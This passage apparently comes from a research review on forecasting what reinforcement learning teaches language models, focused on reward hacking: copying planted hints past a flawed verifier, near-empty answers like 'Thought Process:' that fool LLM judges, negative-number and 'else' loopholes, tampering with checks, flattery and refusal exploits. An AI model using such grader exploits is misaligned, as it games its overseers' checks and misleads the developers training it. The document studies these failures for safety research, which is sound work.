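The first stage gave the model partial credit until it occasionally wrote complete solutions, without ever showing it one. Each step sampled 768 programs, so even a success rate of one in 1,000 would provide about 350 successes over 450 steps. Pass@128 did not reveal this possibility because it counts only complete successes. Best-of-128 scored by the share of tests passed would presumably have selected programs that looked better than average even before training.

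Training on related tasks could replace the partial credit. Training first on easier puzzles and then on another pattern-matching family led to near-complete success, but an intermediate family of similar difficulty that involved comparing numbers did not help. Staged training did not solve a harder family, where the share of passed tests rose a little and then stalled, and the model never wrote a fully correct program.

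Outside help can also get a model past the barrier. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) gave models a few worked solutions from a teacher for problems at the edge of their ability, then continued with RL. Average pass@256 rose 9.8 percentage points above the starting models', whereas plain RL lowered it by 0.5 points. This shows that RL can build on a teacher's solutions, but those solutions added information that the starting model's own samples didn't contain.

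In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a small model from scratch to rewrite strings of symbols one rule at a time. They then used RL with no teacher and a reward only for reaching the right final symbol. On harder problems, the step-by-step solution was too long for the model's limit of 256 tokens. The starting model solved none of the 32 hardest problems in 1,024 attempts each, but after RL, the model could solve such problems within 16 attempts.

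It did so by combining rules. For example, if "ae" reduces to "c" and "bc" reduces to "a", then "bae" can go straight to "a". The starting model's training data contained no such shortcuts. Most of the problems in the RL training mix were easier, and successes on them gave RL something to reinforce. RL first strengthened the single steps and only later merged them.

Abdulsalam and colleagues also tried rejection fine-tuning, which repeatedly samples from the current model and trains it to imitate the successful responses, a process close to repeated selection followed by distillation. It improved faster than GRPO at first but leveled off sooner, and it produced many invalid shortcuts. Imitation trains the model to copy everything in a successful response, including its mistakes, while GRPO also makes features less likely if they are more common in failures. A developer who simulated RL with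 rounds of selection and imitation could therefore underestimate how far RL goes beyond the starting model.

### Changing how much rare successes count

The loss of rare solutions may owe more to the usual training objective than to RL in general. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a method called MaxRL. Ordinary RL maximizes the average success rate p over prompts, while MaxRL aims at the average of log p, which can be written as

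log p = −[(1−p) + (1−p)²/2 + (1−p)³/3 + …].

The term (1−p)^k is the probability of failing k times in a row, so the objective rewards improvements in pass@k at every k. Ordinary RL uses only the first term. With N samples per prompt, MaxRL can use only about the first N terms. In practice, it divides a prompt's update by the number of successful samples instead of the total number of samples.

This changes which prompts have the most influence. The table shows how much weight each method gives to an improvement in p, with 16 samples per prompt for MaxRL.

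| Success rate on the prompt | Ordinary RL | GRPO | MaxRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 10 | 14 |
| 50% | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 99% | 1 | 10 | 1 |

GRPO gives as much weight to a prompt that the model almost always solves as to one it almost never solves, while MaxRL emphasizes only the hard prompts. In tests with two Qwen3 models on four mathematics benchmarks, MaxRL had a higher pass@k than the starting model in seven of eight comparisons, while GRPO's pass@k got worse at large k. The experiment shows that RL needn't narrow what a model can solve. But because MaxRL still learns nothing from a prompt on which every sample fails, the experiment is weaker evidence than DELTA that training can reach solutions with almost no initial probability.

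### Predicting whether a run learns a rare action

These studies leave open how rare a behavior has to be before RL misses it. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) answer this in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* for a small puzzle world where they control how often the starting model takes the right action.

The player has to get past obstacles, such as a locked chest, and has two tools for each. The usual tool, here a key, normally works 80% of the time. In some games the rule has changed, so the key never works and the other tool, say a hammer, does. A failed key could mean bad luck or a changed rule. If rules change 5% of the time, the probability of a change is 21% after one failure and 57% after two. The best strategy is to try the key twice and then switch.

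Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues trained small language models from scratch on 9 million games each. They varied how rare the right switch was by mixing games in which the player switched at sensible moments with games in which it switched too late. The right switch ranged from one in 23 to one in 23,000 of the decisions made after two failures. They then applied GRPO with a reward of 1 for leaving the room in time. A standard run consisted of 102,400 attempts.

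Nearly all runs learned to switch for either all nine tested rules or none. Of 210 runs at different levels of rarity, 138 learned it for none, 53 for all nine, and 19 for some. Runs with the same settings could end at opposite extremes.

The expected number of successful groups, which researchers can compute before training, predicted a run's chance of learning the switch. The model can learn the switch from a group of attempts at one problem only if the group is successful, meaning that at least one attempt switches at the right moment and wins. If each attempt has probability q of doing this, a group of N attempts is successful with probability 1 − (1−q)^N. Adding up these probabilities over all groups in the run gives the expected number. Across 400 runs, the chance of learning the switch was one in ten when the expected number was 10, even when it was about 35, and nine in ten when it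 was 80.

The number of groups predicted success better than the number of attempts did. With the most frequent switch, nine of ten runs succeeded with groups of four but only one of ten with groups of 256, even though both made the same number of attempts. Large groups concentrate the successes in fewer updates, and a second success in a group adds little. Splitting the same total budget across several starts also hurt. The model learned the switch at least once in nine of ten cases with one start, seven with two, five with four and three with eight.

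A larger budget made apparently undiscoverable actions learnable. When the switch appeared in one of 232 decisions, none of the standard runs learned it. With four to eight times the budget, 15 of 20 runs did, almost exactly as many as the count predicted. The fitted curve gives similar odds for a hypothetical action that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, with groups of four:

| Attempts in the run | Expected successful groups | Chance of learning the action |
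|---|---|---|
| 102,400 | 10 | 10% |
| 409,600 | 41 | 58% |
| 819,200 | 82 | 91% |

In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool on one of the nine rules during RL, yet its probability of switching tools on that rule rose by 93 percentage points. Training on the other rules had taught it the general habit of changing tools after repeated failure.

### What absence from a sample says about exploits

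An exploit that never appears in M samples could still have a rate of about 3/M, by the same calculation that Wu and colleagues applied to correct answers. A training run with T attempts on similar prompts could then encounter it up to 3T/M times, even if its rate never rose. If the odds from the puzzle world applied, keeping the chance of learning the exploit below one in ten would require fewer than about 10 encounters, so M would have to be at least 30% of T. A run of a million attempts would therefore require 300,000 samples without a single instance. Best-of-1,000 on a few dozen prompts gives only tens of thousands of samples, which is far too few.

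Because exploits can carry over between prompts, the relevant count is the total across all training prompts, and sampling heavily from only the most important ones isn't enough. Carry-over is most likely when the exploit is an instance of a general habit. An agent might learn on some tasks to tamper with the check whenever an honest attempt fails, then do the same on tasks where it had never tampered. So it makes sense to sample from the whole training mix and to look for the habit rather than one form of it.

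Training can also make a rare exploit rarer. In puzzle runs far below the threshold, RL kept reinforcing the usual tool and cut the starting model's small probability of the switch by between a quarter and a half. Best-of-n with a very large n might therefore find exploits that a trained policy would have lost.

### From checked answers to learned reward models

The basic lesson applies well to RL with a learned reward model, which also reinforces only the responses it samples. The number of successful groups is harder to apply, because a learned reward model rarely gives two responses the same score, so nearly every group changes the policy. For exploits that come in degrees, such as padding, the reward model already provides the partial credit that Sun and colleagues had to add by hand.

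The count fits better for an exploit that appears whole in a single response and scores far above everything else. When GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, one response that scores far above 15 similar ones gets a weight of about 3.9, the same as one correct answer among 15 wrong ones. An exploit that scores only slightly above good honest responses is reinforced much less each time, and the model might need to sample it many more times to learn it.

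The mathematics results transfer less well to reward model exploits. Yue and colleagues' nearly nested sets concern correct answers to hard problems, which take many correct steps. Exploits can be much easier to produce than correct proofs, so RL might often find new exploits even if it rarely finds new mathematics. Using pass@k also assumes that the best of the k samples can be identified, which may not be possible with a flawed reward model.

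Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues tested only GRPO, with models of up to 85 million parameters in a world where all the rules share one pattern. That shared pattern probably made it easier for the habit to spread. Changing the training recipe moved the threshold, and lower learning rates required two to three times as many successful groups. The threshold of 35 therefore can't be used as a safety limit for other models, and a developer would have to measure it again for a learned reward model.

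## Exploits found in training runs with flawed graders

Several teams have trained models against flawed graders and found that an exploit came to dominate the models' outputs. Whether they could have foreseen this using best-of-n depends partly on how often the starting model already produced the exploit, which few of the studies report. In one case where researchers measured this rate, the exploit was so common that a handful of samples would have revealed it, yet they would have predicted from best-of-n results that training would make the model more accurate.

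### A common exploit that best-of-n would have made look harmless

In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) trained a small language model on puzzles in which a rule replaces each of six digits with a pair of digits. The answer is the resulting 12-digit string, but the verifier, the program that assigns the reward, checks only the last two digits. Each prompt also includes a hint that ends in the right two digits but contains an error before them. Copying the hint therefore earns the full reward for a wrong answer.

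Before RL, Moya and colleagues deliberately made the exploit common by fine-tuning the model on a mixture of correct solutions, copied hints and answers with a wrong last digit. They then ran 20 rounds of GRPO without a KL penalty, using only 320 responses per run. On test puzzles, the share of answers that the verifier accepted rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share of correct answers fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. The pattern was the same in all five runs.

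The starting rates are enough to calculate what best-of-n would have done. Every accepted response scores 1, so best-of-n chooses among them at random. With a large n, nearly every batch contains an accepted response, so the share of correct answers approaches 30.5/69.5, or about 44%. The table compares this with the KL-regularized optimum, assuming the same starting rates on every prompt.

| | Accepted | Correct |
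|---|---|---|
| Starting model (measured) | 69.5% | 30.5% |
| Best-of-2 (calculated) | 90.7% | 39.8% |
| Best-of-4 (calculated) | 99.1% | 43.4% |
| KL-regularized optimum, β = 0.2 (calculated) | 99.7% | 43.7% |
| After GRPO (measured) | 99.4% | 2.2% |

Best-of-4 and the trained policy have almost the same proxy reward, but one is right about 20 times as often as the other. Matching the two methods by proxy reward worked fairly well in Gao and colleagues' experiments, but it would have been badly misleading here.

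The calculation assumes that the verifier accepts every correct answer, which it does because a correct answer always ends in the right two digits. It also assumes that ties are broken at random. Returning the first accepted response would give the same result, but preferring shorter or more probable responses could favor either copied hints or correct answers.

Starting rates probably differ between prompts, but Moya and colleagues report only averages over 32 test prompts. Suppose the model answers a prompt correctly with probability g and gives an accepted wrong answer with probability h. With a large n, best-of-n is then correct with probability g/(g + h), which is at least g and at most 1 − h. The average over prompts must therefore lie between 30.5% and 60.9%, however much the rates vary. The 44% figure is uncertain because of this variation and because it comes from only 39 correct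 answers among 89 accepted ones. But with this verifier and random ties, drawing more samples can't make a correct answer less likely on any prompt.

The same bounds apply to the KL-regularized optimum. It multiplies the probability of every accepted response to a prompt by the same factor, so the ratio of correct answers to copied hints stays the same as in the starting model. GRPO changed this ratio drastically, though the change earned no extra reward. Restricting the starting model to its accepted responses would take about 0.36 nats of KL divergence, but the measured shift in the proportions of correct, copied and rejected answers implies at least 0.8 nats. The collapse must therefore come from the way training changed the model, since the objective didn't favor copied hints over correct answers.

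A second starting mixture gave the same pattern. GRPO reduced correctness from 31.2% to 0.5%, while the best-of-n calculation gives an increase to 39%.

A developer who checked the selected answers against the true solutions would still have noticed the problem, since more than half of those answers would have been copied hints. But the gold-reward curve would have risen anyway, and looking only at that curve could have led the developer to conclude wrongly that the verifier was good enough for training.

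### Why training favored copying

In a policy with one logit per response, policy gradients favor the more common of two equally rewarded responses. Moya and colleagues use this to show how an exploit that starts out more common than correct answers can grow at their expense.

But that effect is too weak to explain the collapse. If a policy had only three possible responses and started at the measured rates, exact policy-gradient training would still leave it correct about 27% of the time when its acceptance rate reached 99.4%.

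The design of the task suggests a stronger cause. Many of the rejected answers were probably correct except for the last digit, since the model had learned from examples of that kind. If so, they resemble correct answers much more than copied hints. In effect, the model either copies the hint, which the verifier always accepts, or works out the answer, which the verifier accepts only half of the time at the start. If training changes only how often the model copies, then by the time acceptance reaches 99.4%, the model copies 98.8% of the time and 0.6% of its answers are correct. For the other mixture, the same calculation gives 1.9% correct answers. Both figures are within two percentage points of what Moya and colleagues measured.

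Best-of-n doesn't have this bias because it chooses among finished answers. It treats a correct answer that passes the same as a copied hint, even if several similar attempts failed. During training, those failed attempts make the model less likely to try to work out the answer at all.

Moya and colleagues give a general condition for the exploit's share of accepted responses to grow under exact policy-gradient training. Let s_G, s_H and s_N be the average gradients of the log-probabilities of correct, exploiting and rejected responses, and let q be the exploit's share of accepted responses. The share grows when

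(s_H − s_G)·(s_G − s_N) + q·‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0.

The first term, called leakage, is positive if the change that favors correct responses over rejected ones also favors exploits over correct responses. The second term, called hack bias, is never negative. If correct and rejected responses are so similar that s_G and s_N are nearly equal, leakage is close to zero and the exploit's share grows even if it starts small.

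In a simulated task with exact gradients, Moya and colleagues varied only the features of the rejected responses. In every version, the verifier initially accepted two thirds of responses, and 30% of those were exploits. Best-of-n would therefore have had the same gold-reward curve each time, but training had three different outcomes:

| Leakage at the start | Hack bias at the start | Correctness during training | Correctness under best-of-n (calculated) |
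|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | Falls after a brief rise | Rises from 47% to 70% |
| −1 | 1.2 | Rises, then falls | Rises from 47% to 70% |
| −3 | 1.2 | Rises throughout | Rises from 47% to 70% |

The starting rate of an exploit is therefore not enough to predict how common it will become during training. In this simulation, the outcome depended on what the failed responses were like, which has no effect on best-of-n once a batch contains an accepted response.

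A KL penalty might have helped in the language-model experiment, because the optimum it defines is about 44% correct. But Moya and colleagues prove that the penalty limits only how far the policy moves, not in which direction. Their bound requires a penalty coefficient β of about 15 to guarantee that the exploit's rate rises by no more than 10 percentage points. At that strength, the optimum's acceptance rate would be only 70.9%, barely above the starting model's. A weaker penalty could work in practice, but the bound doesn't guarantee it.

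Information about correctness worked much better. Moya and colleagues checked a random quarter of the accepted responses during training, about 72 per run, and used the results to push the policy away from copied hints. With the same starting model and the same flawed verifier, the final policy was correct 95.2% of the time. The checks were essential because the verifier's records would look the same whether the accepted answers were right or wrong. A best-of-n experiment without an independent gold reward has the same problem.

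### Near-empty answers that a judge accepted

Many training runs use a language model as the grader, which compares an answer with a reference solution and replies yes or no. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a run in which this went wrong. Qwen2.5-7B was trained on questions from a range of subjects, with the much larger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the grader. The answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens while the KL divergence surged. On 5,000 other questions, 94% of the final model's answers were just the words "Thought Process:", and nearly all the rest were similar openings with no solution after them. The grader accepted about 90% of these answers.

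Zhao and colleagues don't report how often the starting model gave near-empty answers. The run's settings allow at most 120,000 responses, four for each of 30,000 questions. If the rate had stayed at one in a million, the run would have had only an 11% chance of sampling any near-empty answers. So probably either the starting model gave them more often than one time in a million, or earlier updates made them more common, perhaps by favoring shorter answers.

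The starting model could produce such an answer, though rarely. The opening words are an ordinary way to begin a solution, and only stopping there is unusual. Suppose 10% of the starting model's responses began with those words and one in 1,000 of those stopped there. One response in 10,000 would then be near-empty, and the training run would sample about 12 of them even if the rate never rose. A best-of-64 experiment on 100 questions would have a 47% chance of containing at least one.

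Best-of-n could sample the exploit without selecting it. If the judge accepted half of all ordinary responses and 90% of near-empty ones, best-of-n would return a near-empty answer on about one question in 5,600, however large n was. A yes-or-no judge gives every accepted answer the same score, so increasing n no longer makes the exploit more likely to be selected once nearly every batch contains an accepted response. On questions where the judge accepts almost nothing else, however, a large n would eventually return the near-empty answer, so a developer looking for this kind of exploit should read the selected answers to the hardest questions first.

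Under these assumptions, the collapsed policy is also far from the KL-regularized optimum. The run had a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01, but the optimum would have kept near-empty answers about as rare as best-of-n does. As with the copied hints, the likely explanation is that the same behavior works on almost every prompt. Stopping after the opening raises the reward on most questions, while the model has to work out a different correct answer for each one. Zhao and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

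Zhao and colleagues did show that developers can find such exploits without sampling from the starting model. They gave judges fixed strings in place of answers, including single punctuation marks. The judge from the collapsed run accepted "Thought process:" as correct on 67% to 91% of questions, depending on the benchmark. They also searched a collection of 1.5 million short texts for phrases similar to the ones that had worked. GPT-4o accepted one of these phrases, "Let's do this step by step.", on half of a set of grade-school math problems.

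This test took only a few strings and revealed a weakness that a much larger best-of-n experiment could have missed. But the tester has to guess what might fool the judge, and the test can't show whether a policy would learn to exploit the weakness. To fix the weakness, Zhao and colleagues trained two new judges with 20,000 extra examples of solutions cut off after the first sentence, all labeled as wrong. The smaller one, with 7 billion parameters, accepted the test strings at most 2.9% of the time on any benchmark.

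### Planted loopholes with unknown starting rates

In other experiments, researchers plant a loophole so they know exactly which behavior to count. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) did this in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* to test a method for detecting exploits. Their flawed math verifier accepts the correct answer or any negative number. Their flawed code verifier accepts any program that passes the tests or contains the keyword "else". The researchers trained models with RL until each earned more reward than a model trained without the loophole. On math problems, some models learned to leave their reasoning unchanged and put a minus sign in front of the final answer.

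Wang and colleagues use the starting model as the baseline for detection, assuming that it doesn't exploit the loophole. The assumption may be reasonable if exploitation means deliberately taking a shortcut. But training reinforces any wrong response that the verifier accepts. Ordinary programs often contain "else", so many of the starting model's failed attempts would probably have earned the full reward by accident.

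A developer who knows about a loophole can measure its starting rate as the share of responses in a best-of-n batch that pass the flawed verifier but fail the corrected one. Wang and colleagues use the same test to identify exploits after training. For the math loophole, the result could be misleadingly reassuring. Suppose the starting model solves a problem 30% of the time and gives a wrong negative answer 0.5% of the time. With a large n, best-of-n would then be correct 98% of the time. But adding a minus sign earns the full reward on nearly every problem, including those the model can't solve, so once an RL run samples it a few times, the reward strongly favors making it routine.

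In another version, the prompt for a coding task contained the solution, and Wang and colleagues saw exploitation in the earliest checkpoints they evaluated. The starting model may already have copied the solution often, or it may have learned to do so within a few updates.

In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose a measure meant to separate failures that RL creates from those the starting model already had. They trained models to answer questions about images, using rewards that in some cases strongly favored refusing to answer. With one such reward, a stronger model acting as judge classified 42.6% of the smallest trained model's responses as exploits. They then looked only at prompts where the trained model's response earned more proxy reward than the starting model's. In several settings, the exploit rate was higher on these prompts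 than overall, and the researchers conclude that RL actively creates new failures.

Best-of-n could produce the same result without creating any new exploits. Suppose a starting model refuses 20% of harmless requests, and the reward model always scores a refusal above an answer. Best-of-8 would refuse on 83% of prompts. On prompts where its response outscored a single response from the starting model, the exploit rate would be 100%, higher than the overall rate, even though every refusal came from the starting model. The measure shows that optimization made rewarded failures more common. Showing that RL had produced exploits beyond those of the starting model would require comparing it with many samples from that model per prompt.

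Yao and colleagues also ran a stress test that gave a reward of 5 for one exact refusal phrase and −1 for everything else. Training reached high rewards without any partial credit, so the model must have produced the phrase at some point, most likely because the starting model already used it occasionally.

In the stress test, the exploit rate depended heavily on the RL algorithm. The judge classified 45.5% of the 8-billion-parameter model's responses as exploits after training with one algorithm and about two thirds after training with another. Best-of-n would have given the same forecast for both algorithms.

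### Exploits that appear only when a policy searches for them

Ordinary RL finds exploits as a by-product of maximizing reward. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) trained a policy specifically to find them. The policy earned reward for responses that one reward model scored high and a second scored very low, with the second score weighted about ten times as heavily. Because the two models usually agree on ordinary responses, a large disagreement suggests that a response is off-distribution, and the low second score suggests that it is bad.

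The strict test counts an attack as successful if the targeted reward model scores the response above the starting model's average, but the gold reward is at least 1.96 standard deviations below the starting model's average. The adversarial policy succeeded on all 128 test prompts. An ordinary policy, trained for three times the number of steps that gave the best performance, succeeded on only 1.3%. Most of its responses were still good, with minor quirks such as excessive formatting.

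Bukharin and colleagues report no starting rate and no best-of-n comparison, so part of this gap could reflect how the two policies searched. A rough calculation suggests that sampling could also find responses that pass the strict test. If the two scores were jointly normal over the starting model's responses, about one response in 430 would qualify at a correlation of 0.5, and about one in 2,900 at a correlation of 0.7. A developer could draw a few thousand responses per prompt and select for disagreement between the scores instead of proxy reward, but this would mostly find ordinary bad answers that the reward model happened to overrate.

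Attacks on publicly available reward models showed that one gave high scores to responses that simply repeated the prompt, another to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and a third to responses without punctuation. Human judges confirmed 79% to 100% of the attacks, depending on the reward model, compared with 18% to 24% for over-optimized ordinary policies.

Best-of-n would probably never sample some of these exploits. For example, if a response needs 20 punctuation marks and the starting model has an independent 1% chance of omitting each one, the chance that it omits all of them is 10^−40. Real omissions would tend to occur together, so the true probability is higher, but it could still be far too low for any practical n. RL can learn to omit them all gradually, because a response with fewer marks may already earn a slightly higher adversarial reward.

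These results don't predict which exploits would appear in an ordinary run, because an ordinary run doesn't reward the policy for lowering the second score. When Bukharin and colleagues gave the two reward models equal weight, the success rate on training prompts fell from 93% to 16%. The exploits still seem relevant to ordinary training. After adding about 1,000 of them to a reward model's training data as examples of bad responses, the researchers could train ordinary policies for two to three times as many steps before performance declined. This should have helped much less if ordinary RL never drifted toward similar exploits.

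### When the model's knowledge or disposition changes

The rate at which a model uses an exploit before RL varies between models and can change with the information a model is given. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) first taught a model about ways to cheat on coding tasks, through specially written documents or in the prompt. They then trained it with RL in environments where those exploits worked, and it learned to use them. An exploit that emerges in such a run isn't evidence that RL would have discovered it without that information.

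For best-of-n, the relevant starting model is the one trained on the documents and given the training prompt. Samples from an earlier version could miss an exploit that is common when RL begins. Moya and colleagues likewise cite work in which RL amplified exploits that models had learned during fine-tuning. Developers would therefore have to sample again after any change to the model or its prompt, even if the grader stayed the same.

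The tendency to look for exploits can also change during RL. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one run without safety training. They taught each version that its grader rewarded one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often did what the grader supposedly rewarded.

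A best-of-n experiment draws all n responses from a model whose disposition doesn't change. During training, a policy could become more inclined to please its grader and start producing many different exploits, including some it had never sampled or been rewarded for earlier in the run. These exploits could all have starting rates close to zero, so counting each one separately would not reveal the risk.

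## Forecasting reinforcement learning from samples taken before training

Researchers can also use the scored responses from a best-of-n experiment on the starting model to estimate directly how RL will begin to change any behavior they can measure in those responses. These forecasts have worked well early in a run. Later in training they can fail, sometimes predicting a change in the wrong direction, unless researchers add samples from the partly trained policy or data from other runs.

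### The first step of training as a covariance

Let f be a measurable feature of a response, such as its length or whether it contains a list. Best-of-2 multiplies the probability of a response at quantile F by 2F, so the new average of f is the starting model's average of 2F·f. Since F averages ½, subtracting the old average of f gives

change under best-of-2 = 2·Cov(f, F).

The covariance is over the starting model's responses to one prompt, and for several prompts the changes average.

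A small RL step is approximately an exponential-weights step, which multiplies each response's probability by exp(η·r) and renormalizes. Here r is the proxy reward and η is the learning rate. For small η, exp(η·r) is close to 1 + η·r, which gives

change under one RL step ≈ η·Cov(f, r).

The two methods usually agree on the direction of the first change, because a feature that correlates with high scores usually correlates with high ranks too. Outlying scores can make them disagree. In the earlier sycophancy example, nine-tenths of the responses that agree with the user score below the corrections, but the other tenth are extremely flattering and score 12. The average quantile is 0.30 for agreeing responses and 0.70 for corrections, so Cov(f, F) is −0.1 and best-of-2 cuts the agreeing share from 50% to 30%. But the average score is 1.65 for agreeing responses and 1.5 for corrections, so Cov(f,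 r) is about +0.04 and the RL step raises the share.

If the flattering responses scored 10 instead of 12, both covariances would be negative. But at any β below about 80, the KL-regularized optimum would still agree with the user more often than the starting model does. The sign of the first step is very weak evidence about the final policy when a few responses score far above the rest.

GRPO limits the influence of outliers by dividing by the group's standard deviation. A rough calculation with groups of eight and a flattery score of 12 suggests that the first step would lower the agreeing share, as best-of-2 does. Flattering responses would still outscore the others in nearly every group that contained one, so they would keep becoming more common and the agreeing share would eventually rise.

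The RL formula also applies at later steps, but with the covariance taken over the current policy's responses. If f is gold reward, η·Cov(f, r) is the slope of gold reward over training time, so without a KL penalty, gold reward peaks when its covariance with proxy reward falls to zero. Similarly, the slope of the best-of-n curve with respect to n is Cov(f, log F) over the responses that best-of-n returns. Researchers can estimate this slope for many values of n by reweighting one batch of samples taken before training, but for RL that batch directly gives only the initial slope.

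In the ten-feature example, the covariance between gold and proxy reward is 0.9 under the starting model. After four rounds of training it is about −0.5, although average gold reward has only just peaked. New samples taken at that point would show that further training would lower gold reward, before it had visibly fallen.

Like best-of-n, covariance estimates miss features that appear in none of the sampled responses. The estimated covariance for such a feature is zero, so the forecast change is also zero. A large training run generates far more responses than a batch of a few thousand. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a run that generated over 100 million.

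### Forecasting the effect of a changed reward model

Developers often edit a reward model during a project, for example to stop it from favoring long answers, and then have to train a policy to find out whether the edit helped. In *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the covariance between a feature and the difference between the new and old scores could predict the result.

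Wang and colleagues used six policies with 1.7 billion parameters that had already trained for 600 steps against a flawed reward model. They made eight edited versions of this reward model, which gave more or less reward for headers and bold text, list markers, closing summaries and lists of resources. A ninth version, the placebo, was trained to reproduce the original scores. In 54 runs, each policy trained for 200 more steps against each of the nine versions. Before any of these runs, the researchers drew 16 responses to each of 200 prompts from every policy, scored them with all the reward models and finalized their forecasts.

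In two of the eight edits, responses grew so long that many reached the length limit, and a rule set in advance excluded these edits from the main analysis. The remaining six edits and four formatting features gave 24 combinations. For 20 of these, the forecast had the same sign for all six policies, and the predicted direction was correct at the end of training in all 20. The covariance also explained 82% of the standardized change in headers and bold text, list markers and length, or 83% with the two excluded edits included.

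The 82% figure is only partly a prediction. Wang and colleagues fixed the covariances in advance, but they used the results to fit one coefficient per feature, which converts covariance into an amount of change. In a stricter test, they reused these coefficients to predict the effects of switching to three better reward models, trained on more data or from a different base model. The covariance then explained 66% of the change. The forecasts for the three tested policies agreed on the direction of seven changes, and all seven were correct. With GRPO, the method also predicted all 22 directions correctly.

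The directions of the changes were also easier to forecast than their sizes. An alternative forecast, based on how much the score fell when the researchers deleted a feature from a response, got the same 20 directions right but explained only 50% of the change. This was mainly because it explained just 7% of the change in length, compared with 84% for the covariance. Under a reward model that valued headers more, longer responses also scored higher because they tended to contain headers, so training made responses longer. To predict what a policy will learn, researchers need to know which features high-scoring responses have in common, including those that don't raise the score on their own. Best-of-n also selects for these features, though Wang and colleagues didn't test it as a forecast.

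The small size of the changes shows that training was far from the KL-regularized optimum. At that optimum, the first-order theory gives a coefficient of 1/β, or 200 in these runs, but the fitted coefficients were between 41 and 49. In separate runs at three values of β, the early response hardly depended on β, as the formula for a single step predicts. The response later leveled off at roughly half of what the optimum implied, as if β were about 0.0065 larger, perhaps because of finite step sizes or the clipping of updates. This correction did not work for edits that made a feature less valuable, so it isn't a general rule for predicting a trained policy's response from the optimum.

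### When the forecast reverses

Predicting whether an edit reduces overoptimization proved harder than predicting headers and lists. Wang and colleagues measured the gap between proxy and gold reward, using the average of two stronger reward models as the gold reward. They measured every run with the original proxy to keep the scale the same. The forecast was the covariance between this gap and the change in score.

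Over steps 20 to 30, the forecast ranking of the six edits by their effect on the gap nearly matched the actual ranking, with a rank correlation of 0.94. By steps 160 to 200, the order had largely reversed, and the correlation was −0.77. The table shows three of the six edits and two of the switches to better reward models. It gives changes in the gap in standard deviations, relative to a run without the edit or switch, and a negative number means a smaller gap.

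| Change to the reward model | Forecast covariance | Change in gap, steps 20–30 | Change in gap, steps 160–200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headers and summaries worth less, lists and resources worth more | −0.009 | −0.029 | +0.232 |
| All four features worth more | +0.005 | −0.001 | +0.004 |
| Headers and summaries worth more, lists worth less | +0.009 | +0.023 | +0.070 |
| Better reward model, Qwen, 80,000 pairs | −0.065 | −0.103 | −0.380 |
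| Better reward model, Llama, 20,000 pairs | −0.033 | −0.066 | −0.136 |

The edit that looked best both before training and after 30 steps ended with the largest gap. Nearly all of the later change came from falling gold reward. With only six edits, a correlation of −0.77 could be due to chance, but the reversal recurred in a second set of runs with equalized reward spreads (−0.60) and a third with GRPO (−0.83).

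The three better reward models kept their order, and the gap shrank under all of them. Wang and colleagues point out that none of the three rewarded headers less, and the edits that did so moved the policy furthest. The order may also have held because the forecast effects of the better reward models in the table were several times larger than those of the small edits, so later changes had to be larger to alter it.

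A short RL run would not have avoided the mistake, because the actual ranking after about 25 steps also had a correlation of −0.77 with the final one. By contrast, in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, Yuchen et al. extrapolate the final change in a model's weights from an early part of training and retain more than 96% of its reasoning performance. Reasoning performance, however, is a much coarser target than the ranking of several reward models by small differences in gold reward.

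Wang and colleagues also used the covariance to rank 13 earlier attempts to fix the reward, such as length penalties and audits by a stronger judge. They computed it on samples from the model before any RL, which is closer to an ordinary best-of-n experiment. Its rank correlation with the change in the gap was 0.91 to 0.99, but its rank correlation with gold reward was only 0.28 to 0.51. A smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean better responses, since it can also come from lower proxy reward. The researchers already knew how the 13 runs had turned out, so this is weaker evidence than the forecasts they fixed in advance.

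### Recomputing the covariance during training

The covariance changes during training because the policy writes different responses. Under exponential weights with a fixed reward, it changes at a rate of

η·average of (f − average f)·(r − average r)²,

with all averages over the current policy's responses. The squared term gives the most weight to scores far from the average, so the responses that matter most for later training are often the ones that a small batch represents worst.

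In a follow-up experiment, Wang and colleagues edited reward models to make formatting more or less valuable, trained policies on them for 400 steps, then sampled from the policies again. When formatting was less valuable, the incentive to remove it grew to 2.08 times its initial value at β = 0.02. At β = 0.005 the incentive changed sign, so the edited reward model favored formatting relative to the placebo. Responses under that policy were 110 to 170 tokens longer than under the placebo, but the researchers don't know why the sign changed.

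The researchers recommend repeating the calculation at a checkpoint and tracking KL divergence until then. The new estimate needs only a fresh batch of scored responses, so it takes about as much work as the first. It can show that the original forecast no longer applies, but it too covers only the next stretch of training. Their explanation for the reversal also remains incomplete. Across the six edits, the gap tended to increase more when KL divergence was larger. In the follow-up, policies again moved further when formatting became less valuable, but gold reward didn't fall correspondingly.

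### Predicting when an exploit takes over

A developer who already knows that a training environment has a loophole may want to know how long training can continue before the policy mostly uses it. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) studied this in *SimHack* with 325 training runs on programming problems. The runs covered two model sizes (0.6 and 4 billion parameters), two loopholes and 33 training recipes, which differed in learning rate, order of problems or number of responses per problem. *SimHack* defines the onset of reward hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled responses use the loophole.

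The starting rate of the exploit did not determine the onset. Some policies that used it more often before RL took substantially longer to reach 50%. The exponential-weights model suggests one reason. If the exploit earns Δ more reward than the policy's other responses, each step multiplies its odds by exp(η·Δ). Starting from rate p, it reaches 50% after

log((1 − p)/p) / (η·Δ)

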